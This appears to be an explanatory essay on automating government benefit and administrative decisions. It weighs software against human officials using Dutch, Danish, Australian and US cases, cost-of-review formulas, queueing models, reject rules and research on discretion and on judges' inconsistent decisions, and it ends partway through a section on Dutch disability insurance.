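# Automation and human judgement in government decisions: efficiency, flexibility and empathy

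## How government decisions are made and automated

Automated decision-making in government is the use of software to make, or help officials make, decisions about particular people and firms. Roehl (2023), in *Automated decision-making and good administration*, defines an administrative decision as a legally binding decision that settles what is lawful for a specific person or firm in a specific case. Examples include granting unemployment benefit and refusing permission to build a house. Governments issue millions of these decisions a year. In the Netherlands alone, people file about 11 million income tax returns annually, and Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) estimate in *Automated Discretion* that software decides about 90% of them.

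Software makes government decisions quickly, cheaply and the same way every time. Officials are slower and cost more, and two of them may treat the same case differently, but an official can notice that a case is unusual, forgive a mistake or respond to somebody in distress. Some researchers would automate decisions fully, some want officials who can depart from the rules, and others would give software the simple cases and staff the difficult ones. Much of the disagreement arises because they have different parts of a decision in mind, and software handles some parts far better than others.

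### One claim, step by step

Zouridis and colleagues traced how the Social Insurance Bank in the Netherlands runs child benefit, a payment for people with children under 18. After the municipality registers a birth, the child receives a unique number and the population register sends the details to the Bank, whose software fills in an application form. In a standard case, the parent only ever has to check the form. An official adds little for an ordinary family that is comfortable online, but may be the only way to claim for someone who cannot use the form or whose situation the form does not cover.

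The next step is to establish the facts. Software can collect records from other agencies almost at once, and most of the data in the Dutch scheme arrive that way, having been produced in the course of another agency's work. The receiving agency usually stores them without checking their substance and relies on citizens to spot mistakes. A wrong entry can therefore pass through several agencies, each of which bases its own decision on it. Errors are also hard to correct. When an agency withdrew a decision that its system had stored as a code, staff could not delete the code and could only attach a note of the error. An official, by contrast, can telephone the parent, ask for a missing document, or doubt a record that looks wrong.

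Software is strongest at applying the rule. For child benefit, it checks whether the child is under 18 and which age band applies. The amount changes when the child turns 6 and again at 12, and the software makes the change without sending a decision unless the parent asks for one. In 2014 software decided 77% of child benefit applications. A person doing the same sums would mainly add cost, and perhaps mistakes. Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) note that people do poor work on dull, repetitive tasks.

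Civil servants decided the other 23%, either because the software had flagged a possible fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked the necessary information. Even these cases call for fairly little judgement compared with a disability claim in the United States. SOAR Works' *SSA Disability Benefit Application Process* explains that a federal claims representative checks the non-medical conditions and a state agency then decides whether the applicant qualifies medically. No register records whether a bad back stops a particular person from working. Software can sort and summarise the medical file and propose an answer, while an official can question the applicant further, weigh conflicting evidence and take responsibility for the result. Under the Social Security Administration's (2026) operating manual, a claim counts as adjudicated only when an employee with delegated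 authority completes the decision screen or signs the form. In its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts legislation, similarly links the risk of automating a decision to the amount of human cognition it requires.

Then the claimant has to learn the outcome and the reasons for it. Software can write and send the letter. In *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy*, Roehl and Crompvoets (2025) studied four Danish programmes and found that standard passages helped to make such letters formally complete and, up to a point, easier to understand. But the letters explaining farm subsidies often ran to 10–15 pages of text and maps, which left the average farmer with no usable explanation. An official can add a conversation. In a programme for people off work through long illness, one experienced caseworker told clients beforehand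 what the automatic messages would mean, because the messages tended to be cold and rigid. She thought some colleagues did the same, though they did not really discuss it with their manager.

A claimant who disagrees with a decision can usually appeal. In the United States, the Social Security Administration's *Administrative Review Process* runs from reconsideration, through a hearing before an administrative law judge, to the agency's Appeals Council, and claimants may present new information during it. Software can route the appeal, find arithmetic errors, and recalculate with corrected facts. But if the facts were right and the complaint is that the rule fits the case badly, applying the same rule again will produce the same answer, so the claimant needs a person with the power to decide differently.

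### Kindness and power

That power is a form of discretion, which is an official's legal or practical freedom to choose between outcomes in a case. Flexibility is the ability to reach a different outcome when a general rule fits a case badly. Rigidity is applying the rule anyway because nobody is allowed or able to depart from it. Empathy means understanding a person's situation and feelings, and acting on that understanding is a further step.

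Flexibility and empathy are different, though people often confuse them. Suppose a widower files a benefit claim nine days late because he was in hospital. Anna, the official who sees him, listens and understands how frightened he is about the rent, but the system rejects late claims and she has no authority to accept one. Her colleague Bram never asks how the man is feeling, but he reads the hospital letter and grants the claim under a clause for exceptional circumstances. Anna showed empathy, but the man can pay his rent because Bram was flexible. In practice the two help each other, since an official who does not understand why a claim was late may never think of the clause.

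Many real officials in Australia are in Anna's position. Assessors there interview older people who need care at home and enter the answers into a digital tool, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in October 2026 that the law gives assessors no authority to override the tool (replace its result with a different one), even when they judge the result clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Senator David Pocock asked health officials what the assessors were for in that case, and the answer that emerged at the hearing was that they are there to run the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's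 *What are human assessors good for*. The Ombudsman did not test how often the tool classifies people wrongly.

Discretion also produces noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases. Young and colleagues point out that accuracy varies between officials, and from day to day in the same official, because of fatigue or emotional shocks. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes an example from the old Dutch student grants office. The head of the office once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. An identical student whose car nobody noticed would presumably have kept the grant. The office also gave young women less than young men on the ground that they could sew their own clothes. This was bias rather than noise, because it consistently lowered women's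 grants.

Mistakes also differ in who bears the loss. A wrongful refusal denies, cuts or reclaims something a person has a right to, and the claimant bears the loss. A wrongful approval grants something a person has no right to, and taxpayers bear the loss. Demanding more proof from every applicant tends to reduce wrongful approvals and increase wrongful refusals. A single accuracy figure hides this because a family left without income and a small overpayment each count as one error.

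### From caseworkers to system designers

The student grants office is one of two cases on which Bovens and Zouridis built the standard account of how automation changes a public agency. They started from the political scientist Michael Lipsky's concept of street-level bureaucrats, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, much of which Lipsky thought unavoidable. The grants officers were street-level bureaucrats who knew many of their students, rang them to ask how they were getting on, and judged each case as a whole.

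Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print decisions from a template, the office had to define categories of decision, and these determined exactly which information it needed to collect. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, though they remained formally responsible for each grant. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. A new Student Finance Act in 1986 laid down the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officers. From the mid-1990s students increasingly entered their own data, so the form processors began to disappear as well. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which the core staff build, link and maintain systems and nobody handles ordinary cases.

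The Netherlands also automated speeding fines, and did so faster. A police officer used to stop the car, look at the driver, and often give only a reprimand. After 1990, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers used the record to issue a fine, with a fixed amount for each speed band. The new law no longer let a prosecutor reduce the fine of a driver who proved that the road sign had been missing, as the old procedure had.

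Bovens and Zouridis thought that discretion remained, but that it now belonged to designers and legal staff, who decided once, for everybody, what a vague term in a statute means, which data to use for it, and what happens when two definitions of income clash. In the grants system, these staff coded the rules on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Unlike the sewing deduction, an error of this kind affects applicants no matter which caseworker they get. Bovens and Zouridis also saw excessive rigidity as a new sort of arbitrariness, and they proposed hardship clauses so that citizens could raise circumstances the code did not cover.

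The account covers only large "decision factories", such as tax and benefit offices, and leaves out teaching, nursing and policing. It predicts that automation will be easiest where a law has an if/then form, cases are numerous and one central organisation handles them. Later studies, reviewed by Zouridis and colleagues, support the account only in part. Some inspectors kept behaving strategically to protect their freedom of choice, and one Dutch study concluded that discretion had become hidden rather than moved elsewhere. Where the law is complicated, staff can still influence an outcome through the information they enter. Roehl and Crompvoets call the Danish agencies imperfect examples of the system-level type. In three of the four programmes there, software issued 70–80% of decisions without any official, but in the fourth, for people on long-term sick leave, a caseworker handled every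 case.

### Coded rules, predictions and language models

"Software" covers several techniques that fail in different ways. With coded rules, programmers turn the law into explicit conditions and calculations, as in Dutch child benefit. The same input always gives the same output, so coded rules add no noise. They go wrong when the programmer misreads the law, the data are wrong, or the drafters did not foresee the case. They also become outdated when the law changes. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises an Australian investigation from August 2025, whose title refers to changing the law but not the system. The system had automatically cancelled jobseekers' income support without regard to their circumstances. A caseworker can soften a rule for one person, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the system, as Dedyaev (2026) observes in *Hybrid Algorithmic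 Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*.

Statistical prediction programs find patterns that connect the features of past cases with their outcomes, then use those patterns to estimate a value or a risk in a new case. Denmark's system for valuing homes for tax uses more than 100 data points on a property and compares it with 15 others nearby. Such predictions typically fail when the new case differs from its neighbours in some way the data do not capture. If the records reflect past prejudice, the predictions may repeat it. They are also harder to explain, and agencies sometimes accept less accuracy to make them explainable. A Danish head of department told Roehl and Crompvoets that more aggressive methods would have produced better valuations, but that the agency had chosen a method it could explain to homeowners.

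The harm from a bad prediction depends heavily on what the agency does with it. Dedyaev contrasts a Los Angeles County programme that uses predictions to prevent homelessness with MiDAS, a system Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. If Los Angeles wrongly predicts that someone will lose their home, the county spends money on a person who would have kept it without help. MiDAS falsely accused tens of thousands of claimants of fraud.

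Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and generate new text in response to a request. They can read a doctor's letter or a claimant's own account, which a coded rule cannot use until somebody has turned it into fields on a form. This makes them the obvious candidates for judging unclear points. Their errors are harder to spot, because a model may invent a fact or leave the decisive sentence out of a summary and still produce text that reads well. Its answer may also change with the wording of the request, which brings back some of the noise that coded rules remove. A coded system typically stops when data is missing, but a language model can give a confident answer even when the file contains no evidence on the question.

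One decision may involve all of these techniques. A prediction might select a claim for checking, a language model might summarise the documents, and a coded rule might set the amount. When the result is wrong, finding out which part failed can take considerable work.

### Where people come in

Systems differ in how much they leave to people. Roehl describes a range from software that gathers and displays information, through software that suggests a decision, to full automation, in which software makes and issues the decision without a person considering the case. Human review, in which a person examines a case or a software result before or after it takes effect, can describe very different jobs.

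In some agencies a person decides each case, at least on paper, perhaps with a suggestion on the screen. Dutch grants officers in the early 1980s legally decided each case, but in practice they pressed a button. Part of the difficulty is automation bias, the tendency to accept a software result without enough checking. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study of expert systems, programs that encode specialist rules, in which legal quality rose when the program supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where its support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis infer that the half-automated, screen-level office may be the worst of their three types.

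Elsewhere, software issues the decisions and a person monitors the system. The monitor checks totals, samples and warning signs, and can halt the process or have it corrected, but does not consider each claimant. Case numbers are easy to track, but Roehl and Crompvoets found managers who struggled to oversee quality, and one asked whether managers were actually obliged to do so. The software also affects which cases staff see. In the Dutch tax office, programmed risk rules select the returns that go to an official, so a wrong return that triggers no rule is processed without an official seeing it.

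Finally, a person may become involved only on appeal. Under the 1986 student grants system, no official assessed an application unless the student lodged a formal objection, and a driver caught by a speed camera had to appeal before anyone looked at the case. The official who handles the appeal may have real power to put things right, but deals only with people who object. Someone who does not understand the letter, or assumes that the computer must be correct, will not object. Agencies can make objecting easier or harder. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines at first left its telephone number off the penalty notice because it did not want the public to contact it.

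## The costs of automation, human review and delay

Adding an official to a decision costs the agency money and makes the claimant wait longer. On these grounds alone, it is worthwhile only if the official prevents errors that would have done more harm, whether to the claimant or to someone else. Full automation, full review and a mixture can each impose the smallest total burden, depending on the expense of handling claims, the harm done by delays and errors, and the number of errors officials prevent.

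### When a review pays for itself

Suppose software has produced a result for a claim, and the agency has to choose whether an official should check it before it takes effect. Six quantities matter:

- p: the chance that the software's result is wrong
- s: the share of the software's errors that the reviewer corrects
- f: the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils
- L: the loss from one error
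- c: the cost of the review
- d: the cost of waiting for it

When the software is wrong, the reviewer saves L in a share s of cases. When the software is right, the reviewer loses L in a share f of cases. Review is therefore worthwhile when

p·s·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c + d

The cost of running the software drops out, because the agency pays it either way.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, derives almost the same condition without the waiting term. It combines s and f into one number, the chance that a result is still wrong after the review. Under this condition, no single confidence level suits every decision. An agency should check a slightly doubtful result if a mistake would be serious, but accept an equally doubtful one if a mistake would be minor.

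The share of correct results that a reviewer wrongly changes, f, is easy to forget, but it matters most where the software is already good. Suppose the software is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer catches three quarters of its errors. If the reviewer also spoils more than about 1 in 130 correct results, they introduce more errors than they remove, and the agency would do better without the review even if it were free.

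### An invented benefits office

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 80,000 are routine and 20,000 are complex. The software costs $1 a claim and a human review costs $40. The software gets 1% of the routine claims and 16% of the complex ones wrong. Reviewers correct three quarters of the software's errors and never overturn a correct result. Each error costs $600, and waiting costs nothing.

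| Which claims an official checks | Processing cost | Errors left | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.1m | 4,000 | $2.4m | $2.5m |
| All | $4.1m | 1,000 | $0.6m | $4.7m |
| Complex claims only | $0.9m | 1,600 | $0.96m | $1.86m |

Checking only the complex claims is by far the cheapest option. Each complex review prevents 0.12 errors on average (16% × 0.75), which is worth $72, so the agency gains $32 after paying the reviewer. Each routine review prevents only 0.0075 errors on average, worth $4.50, so the agency loses $35.50.

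The answer depends on L, the cost of an error. If L is below $333, the agency should automate every claim. If L is between $333 and $5,333, it should review the complex claims and automate the routine ones, and if L is higher, it should review them all. Someone who wants to automate parking permits and someone who wants an official to review every disability claim might therefore accept the same model and disagree only because they are thinking of different programmes.

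An agency with a limited number of reviews should use them on the cases where the expected saving is largest. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, proves that each further review then saves no more than the one before. In the benefits office, the first 20,000 reviews gain $32 each, and every later one loses money.

The $1.86m result depends heavily on how often reviewers correct the software's errors. If they correct only a quarter of them, checking the complex claims costs $2.82m in total, more than checking nothing. Checking breaks even at a correction rate of about 42%. Reviewers can also spoil correct results. At a correction rate of 75%, a reviewer who spoils 5% of them cuts the gain on each complex claim from $32 to $6.80. Experiments can measure how often real reviewers correct errors.

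Bad sorting has a similar effect. Suppose the agency still reviews 20,000 claims, but half are routine claims it mistook for complex ones, while 10,000 complex claims go through unchecked. The total cost is then $2.535m, again slightly more than full automation. With these numbers, at least 53% of the claims reviewed need to be complex for selective review to cost less than full automation.

Agencies can make reviews faster and correct more errors by telling reviewers where to look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on US food assistance payments before they go out. It assumes that an unguided reviewer needs 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earnings, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. A reviewer following up a specific discrepancy flagged by AI needs 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time.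 Under these assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. But the rates are guesses informed by a few published accounts, and the paper describes AI's ability to find these errors as largely unproven. AI also cannot flag income from an unreported job if nothing in the file hints at it.

### Chow's rule and unknown error rates

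The idea of handing over doubtful cases at a cost comes from early research on pattern recognition, in which machines sort things such as images into classes. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may decline to answer. The system should answer when its most likely answer is probable enough, and otherwise reject the case. If a rejection costs a fifth as much as a mistake, the system should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system needs to know only whether the probability is above 80%, since 88% and 96% lead to the same action. Fairly crude estimates may therefore be enough for triage, the sorting of cases by complexity, risk or urgency to decide who or what handles them.

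In the benefits office, a review costs $40 and an error costs $600, so under Chow's rule a claim would go to an official whenever its chance of error exceeds 6.7%. This is the review formula with no waiting and a reviewer who catches every error. The cut-off rises to 8.9% if the reviewer catches 75% of errors, and to 26.7% if they catch 25%. Complex claims have a 16% chance of error, which is above the 8.9% cut-off but below 26.7%, so having the weak reviewer check them wasted money.

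Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The paper proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A benefits agency could similarly set one threshold for approvals and another for refusals.

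It is hard for an agency to estimate the accuracy of results it sends out unchecked, because it doesn't learn whether they were right, except perhaps through an appeal. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, for a language model backed by human experts. Their algorithm uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the evidence so far, so it sends more answers to the experts early on and accepts more as evidence of good performance builds up. They tested it on mathematical and medical questions with known answers.

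This means spot checks on the benefits office's routine claims can be worth much more than $4.50 each. Coded rules tend to go wrong for everybody at once. Suppose the 1% error rate on routine claims is a 1-in-100 chance each year that a bad software update causes errors in all 80,000. The average cost is still $480,000 a year, but anybody who looked at a few claims after the update would probably notice the problem. Checking 100 claims would cost $4,000 and could prevent most of a $48m loss. The formula leaves out this benefit because it includes only each review's effect on the claim being reviewed.

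### Waiting for an official

So far this section has ignored the effects of waiting. Suppose a single official does the reviews, each review takes an hour on average, and claims arrive at random. Under the simplest standard assumptions about how review times vary, the mean wait before a review starts is ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of the official's time that reviews take up. When reviews take up 80% of the official's time, the mean wait is 4 hours, and at 95% it is 19 hours. At 100% the queue keeps growing. The wait rises so steeply because an hour the official spends idle on Monday cannot be used on Thursday, when six claims arrive together.

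Human review delays the claimant's answer by 5 working hours at 80% load and 20 hours at 95%, including the time spent on the review itself. The $32 gain on a complex claim therefore disappears if each hour of delay costs the claimant more than $6.40 at 80% load, or $1.60 at 95%. If several officials shared one queue, claimants would wait less at the same load, but the queue would still lengthen sharply as the officials approached full capacity.

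Each claim also delays the claims behind it. In the same simple queue, one more claim adds about 25 hours of delay across all claimants at 80% load, and about 400 hours at 95%. If the agency counts everyone's time, a complex review at 95% load is worth adding only if an hour of waiting costs less than 8 cents. Under Saketos and colleagues' rule, the system should call on an expert only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the congestion it causes, so fewer cases qualify as the backlog grows. Their model assumes that experts are always right, which favours human review.

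Queues can also be a reason to automate. If routine claims take up a sixth of the official's time, handing them to software cuts the official's load from 95% to about 80% and the wait for everybody else from 19 hours to about 4.

But saving officials' time on the average case does not always shorten the queue. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) use a more general formula, in which the wait also grows with the variability of the time each task takes. If officials handle every claim by hand in exactly one hour, and 0.8 claims arrive per hour, the mean wait is 2 hours. If they instead check AI drafts, each check might take only half an hour, but 5% of the drafts might contain an error that escapes the check and later takes 8 hours to put right. The average claim would then need only 54 minutes of human time, but the mean wait would rise to 5.5 hours, because other claims would wait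 while officials corrected the errors. Dividing cases between software and staff has a similar drawback, since the cases left for staff are likely to be the least predictable.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer has good reason to check less. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so as the queue lengthens the reviewer should let more drafts through and look less closely at the rest. In the earlier formula, s falls as d rises. The benefits office could design its process around reviewers who catch 75% of errors and find that they catch only 25% in a bad month. This result comes from a mathematical model rather than from watching officials at work. The model assumes that reviewers care about everybody in the queue, so they can have reason to check less even if they are not lazy and do not trust computers blindly.

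### Deciding in advance or case by case

An agency can also save on human judgement by using it once, when writing a rule, instead of in every case. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic account of this choice in law. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, sets out in advance what people must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves someone to decide afterwards what it required in each case. Rules generally cost more to create but less to apply each time, so the case for a rule is stronger the more often a situation comes up.

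An agency might consider writing a rule for people who claim late because they were in hospital. If the rule would cost $50,000 to research, draft and program, plus $1 per claim, and an official can settle each claim for $40, the rule is cheaper if the agency expects more than about 1,280 such claims before the law changes again. If it gets only 20 a year, it should leave them to officials. Each kind of unusual circumstance is too rare to be worth a rule, which is a reason to keep some discretion even in a highly automated programme.

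Kaplow separates this question from how detailed the law should be. A rule can contain a hundred exceptions, and an official can apply a standard crudely. So when a programme treats people rigidly, its rule may be too simple, and a more detailed rule might help as much as an official would. But every claimant may then have to answer more questions, most of which do not concern them. Rules also make it easier for people to find out in advance how they will be treated. A widower who knows that the agency accepts late claims after a hospital stay will send one in, but he may not bother if the decision depends on an official's view of what is exceptional.

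Language models could change this comparison. If a model can apply a vague standard to a particular file for about a dollar, deciding case by case is no longer expensive, and cost is no longer a reason to prefer detailed rules. The argument for using an official would then depend on accuracy, or on something the claimant values about dealing with a person.

### Saving overrides for later

Officials who may depart from a rule usually cannot do so every time. Places may be limited, or a manager may question frequent exceptions. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models an official who can make only a fixed number of overrides over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households need help and there is one place in supported housing. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the official can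 then use an override to give it the place. The gain from an override is the difference between the two households' benefits.

The best policy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected value of saving the override for later. This threshold depends on how many periods and overrides remain. It tends to fall as time runs out, because an unused override is worth nothing at the end. In the smallest case, with two periods and one override, the threshold is the official's expected gain in the second period, counting cases with nothing to gain as zero.

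Suppose that an override would gain nothing half the time and 10 the other half. The average gain is 5, so an official who sees a gain of 10 in the first period should take it. Now suppose that when there is something to gain, it is 2 in nine cases out of ten and 82 in the tenth. The average is still 5, but the official should pass up a gain of 2 and wait. Officials override in half of all first periods in the first situation, but in only one out of twenty in the second. They have more reason to wait when gains are occasionally very large, because an override used on a minor improvement is no longer available when somebody's safety depends on it.

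Pokharel and colleagues prove that the shape of the distribution of gains affects how often the official overrides, but its scale does not. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would also be a hundred times higher, and the official would override just as often. The effect of shape varies a lot. In one family of distributions, a heavier tail reduced first-period overrides by 16%, while in their most extreme example the official almost never overrode in the first period.

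In the review formula, a limited budget of overrides acts as an extra cost. The official's time may be worth only $40, but using the month's last exception could cost a later claimant far more. This is hard on a claimant who applies early with a good but not outstanding case. According to the model, the official is right to refuse them and save the exception for someone with a stronger case, even though that person may never apply.

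Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with practice using records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, before the system adopted formal scoring tools. Caseworkers placed households either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. No written routine existed, so the researchers reconstructed one by training a short decision tree to predict placements from 34 facts about each household. About 21% of placements differed from the tree's prediction, and the researchers counted these as overrides.

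Caseworkers responded to free places in transitional housing. After a week in which 4.4 more households than average (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would override the tree's prediction and send a household to a shelter were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override, from shelter to transitional housing, were 10% higher, though this could be chance. Overrides in general were more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal fiscal year starts.

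The data fit the model but are a weak test of it. As the researchers acknowledge, almost any model in which caseworkers pay attention to scarcity would predict that they respond to empty places. Households that wait over a weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, which could explain the Monday pattern even if caseworkers were not rationing overrides. The reconstructed routine is also only a guess at what caseworkers regarded as normal. A more flexible program predicted placements much better than the short tree, so some of the "overrides" may have been routine decisions that the tree was too simple to capture. Above all, the records do not show how much each household gained from an override, so nobody can tell whether caseworkers were saving overrides for the cases where they would do the most good.

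*Discretionary Trees* (2023), an earlier study of the same system by the same researchers, offers better evidence that the caseworkers' judgement was useful. Households that caseworkers moved up to more intensive help had larger estimated benefits than randomly chosen households would have had. For households they moved down, the estimated loss was typical. Although these are only estimates, since nobody can observe how the same family would have fared in the other placement, they suggest that the caseworkers knew something the routine left out.

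### What a single loss figure hides

The benefits office counted every error as a $600 cost, which made it look sensible to check both refusals and approvals of complex claims. Suppose $600 is the average of wrongful refusals, which cost the claimant $1,100, and equally common wrongful approvals, which cost taxpayers $100. A $40 review then saves an average of $132 on a complex refusal but only $12 on a complex approval. If half the complex claims end in refusal and the error rate is the same for both outcomes, checking only the refusals reduces the total cost from $1.86m to $1.58m. This resembles approve-only automation, in which software may grant all or part of a request but only a person may refuse it.

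Even these figures are based on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. A family that cannot pay its rent presumably suffers more from losing $600 than taxpayers do from sharing the same loss. An agency could give the family's loss more weight, but it could not use a queueing model to determine how much.

The overrides in *Budgeting Discretion* raise the same problem. Each one moves a place from a worse-off household to one that would benefit more. If the needier household would gain 20 and the other 30, the override adds 10 to total welfare. But anyone who gives the needier household's gains more than 1.5 times the weight of the other's should oppose it. The St. Louis caseworkers generally used their discretion on less vulnerable households. That may have been good judgement about who would benefit or a departure from the principle of helping the neediest first, and the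 size of the gains cannot settle which.

An agency may also count only the losses that affect its own budget. The federal government has historically paid the full cost of US food assistance benefits. From October 2027, Chohlas-Wood explains, states whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay a share, starting at 5% of the benefits they issue. The error rate covers both overpayments and underpayments, but auditors calculate it from a sample of households that already receive benefits, so it leaves out families that the state has wrongly turned away. For a state that looks only at this penalty, L is zero for those families, and reviewing their refusals would never be worth the money. The state might even reduce its penalty by demanding more proof from everybody.

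Other harms can occur even when the decision is correct. The formula counts L only when a result is wrong, so it assigns no cost to a correct refusal, even if the letter is cold and the process humiliating. Dignity could be included by adding a benefit to each review for the value of dealing with a person. If that benefit were worth more than $35.50 to the average routine claimant, the benefits office should check all 100,000 claims, even though software decides 99% of the routine ones correctly. The value could also be negative. The Dutch students whose grants officer thought that women could sew their own clothes would have been better off with an automated decision, and some people would rather fill in a form than explain their debts or their illness to a stranger.

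## The case for automating decisions fully

People who favour full automation compare software with real officials, who forget things, get tired and disagree with each other. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that governments have always run on algorithms, since brains and committees follow procedures too, often badly and in ways outsiders cannot inspect. On this view, an imperfect program should replace an official if it does the same task better.

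The case for full automation rests on four premises, some of which have good evidence behind them and some of which have little. Waiting harms claimants, so a quick decision has value even when it is no more accurate than a slow one. People in similar cases should get similar results, but officials often fail to deliver this because their judgements are biased and vary without good reason. An agency can inspect a coded rule and correct it for everybody at once. Staff who no longer handle ordinary claims can spend their time on people who need help.

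### Waiting and paperwork

US disability examiners get their cases more or less at random within each office. *Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) used this to measure how waiting affects people who apply for disability insurance. The average examiner took about three months, and slow examiners took almost two months longer than fast ones. Slow examiners granted benefits about as often as fast ones, so later differences between their applicants should come from the wait. Waiting an extra 2.1 months cut the share of applicants who later did substantial paid work by 0.36 percentage points (3.5%) and annual earnings by $178 (5.1%). Applicants have good reason to stay out of work while they wait, and the researchers suspect that applicants' skills fade in the meantime.

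The loss per person is modest, and automating the first decision would remove only part of the wait. The average applicant waited 14.1 months for a final decision, largely because nearly half challenged the first one. A program that wrongly refused more people could lengthen the average wait by causing more appeals, even if it decided every claim within a second.

Claimants also lose benefits because they fail to send in a form. Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, renewed members automatically during the pandemic. After this policy expired in 2023, nearly a third of members lost their coverage, mostly for procedural reasons such as missing paperwork, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025). Some of them had presumably stopped qualifying, but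 a state can protect the others by checking wage records and other data it already holds, and renewing them without asking for anything. When the federal government helped four states to do this more often, more people kept their coverage and fewer lost it over paperwork, according to researchers including Pamela Herd of the University of Michigan. TechTarget reports that they used enrolment data from March 2023 to March 2024.

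In this design, though, software only grants renewals. If the records are not enough to decide, the state sends the member a form. Denmark did something similar in 2020, when it gave 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received a pension, student grant or certain other benefits that April. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) explains that the law let a pension administrator compile a list from public registers and pay about 2.2 million people without an application. Anyone the registers had missed could apply. These programmes are good evidence for automatic approvals but provide little evidence about automatic refusals.

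Most US states were still working to raise their automatic renewal rates in 2025, according to Georgetown CCF's *2025 Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment and Renewal Policies Survey* (2025). But Penn LDI notes that the 2025 federal budget law delayed simpler eligibility procedures for people who have both Medicaid and Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people.

### The lottery between officials

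If the result of a disability or asylum claim depends on which judge hears it, the claimant is in effect entering a lottery. In *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who co-wrote the book *Noise*, describes three sources of this variation. One judge may be stricter than another overall. One may doubt claims about depression but accept claims about chronic pain, while a colleague does the opposite. And the same judge may be stricter when tired. Sunstein argues that algorithms remove all of this variation, though language models are a partial exception.

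US judges differ widely in how often they grant disability appeals. In *Social Security Disability* (2017), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, analysed appeals from 2007 to 2015. It estimated how often different judges would grant a typical claim, holding constant the claimant's age and impairment, the hearing office and other factors. The gap between a lenient judge (95th percentile) and a strict one (5th percentile) was as large as 46 percentage points.

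GAO's *Asylum* (2016) analysed 595,795 applications decided between 1995 and 2014. For cases from May 2007 onwards, it estimated that an applicant with average characteristics would face grant rates that varied between judges by 47 percentage points after applying on their own initiative, and by 57 points after applying as a defence against deportation. GAO had no data on the merits of each case, so part of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from TRAC, a nonprofit that collects court data, reports that one judge in San Francisco granted 4.8% of applications and another granted 97.1%. These are raw figures, so the same caution applies even more to them.

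These figures all compare judges near the extremes, but most people get a judge somewhere in between. If the disability judges' rates follow a bell curve, a 46-point gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles means that judges differ from the mean by about 11 points on average. Making all of them equally lenient would then change at least one decision in nine.

The effect looks smaller among the examiners who make the first decision. Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated in *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* that the result could depend on the examiner for 23% of applicants. But Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023) point out in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards* that this figure compares the strictest examiner with the most lenient. The estimated share of awards that would change if all examiners were equally lenient was roughly a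 tenth as large.

### What the Dutch assessors added

Garcia-Gomez and colleagues studied Dutch disability insurance, which already relies heavily on software. A doctor records what the applicant can still do. An assessor enters this into a program, along with the applicant's education and skills, and the program searches a database for suitable jobs. The benefit depends on how far the applicant's earning capacity has fallen:

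degree of disability = (1 − possible earnings now ÷ earnings before) × 100

An applicant must have lost at least 35% of their earning capacity to receive anything. Someone who used to earn €2,000 a month and could now earn €1,300 just qualifies, but someone who used to earn €1,900 and could now earn the same €1,300 gets nothing.

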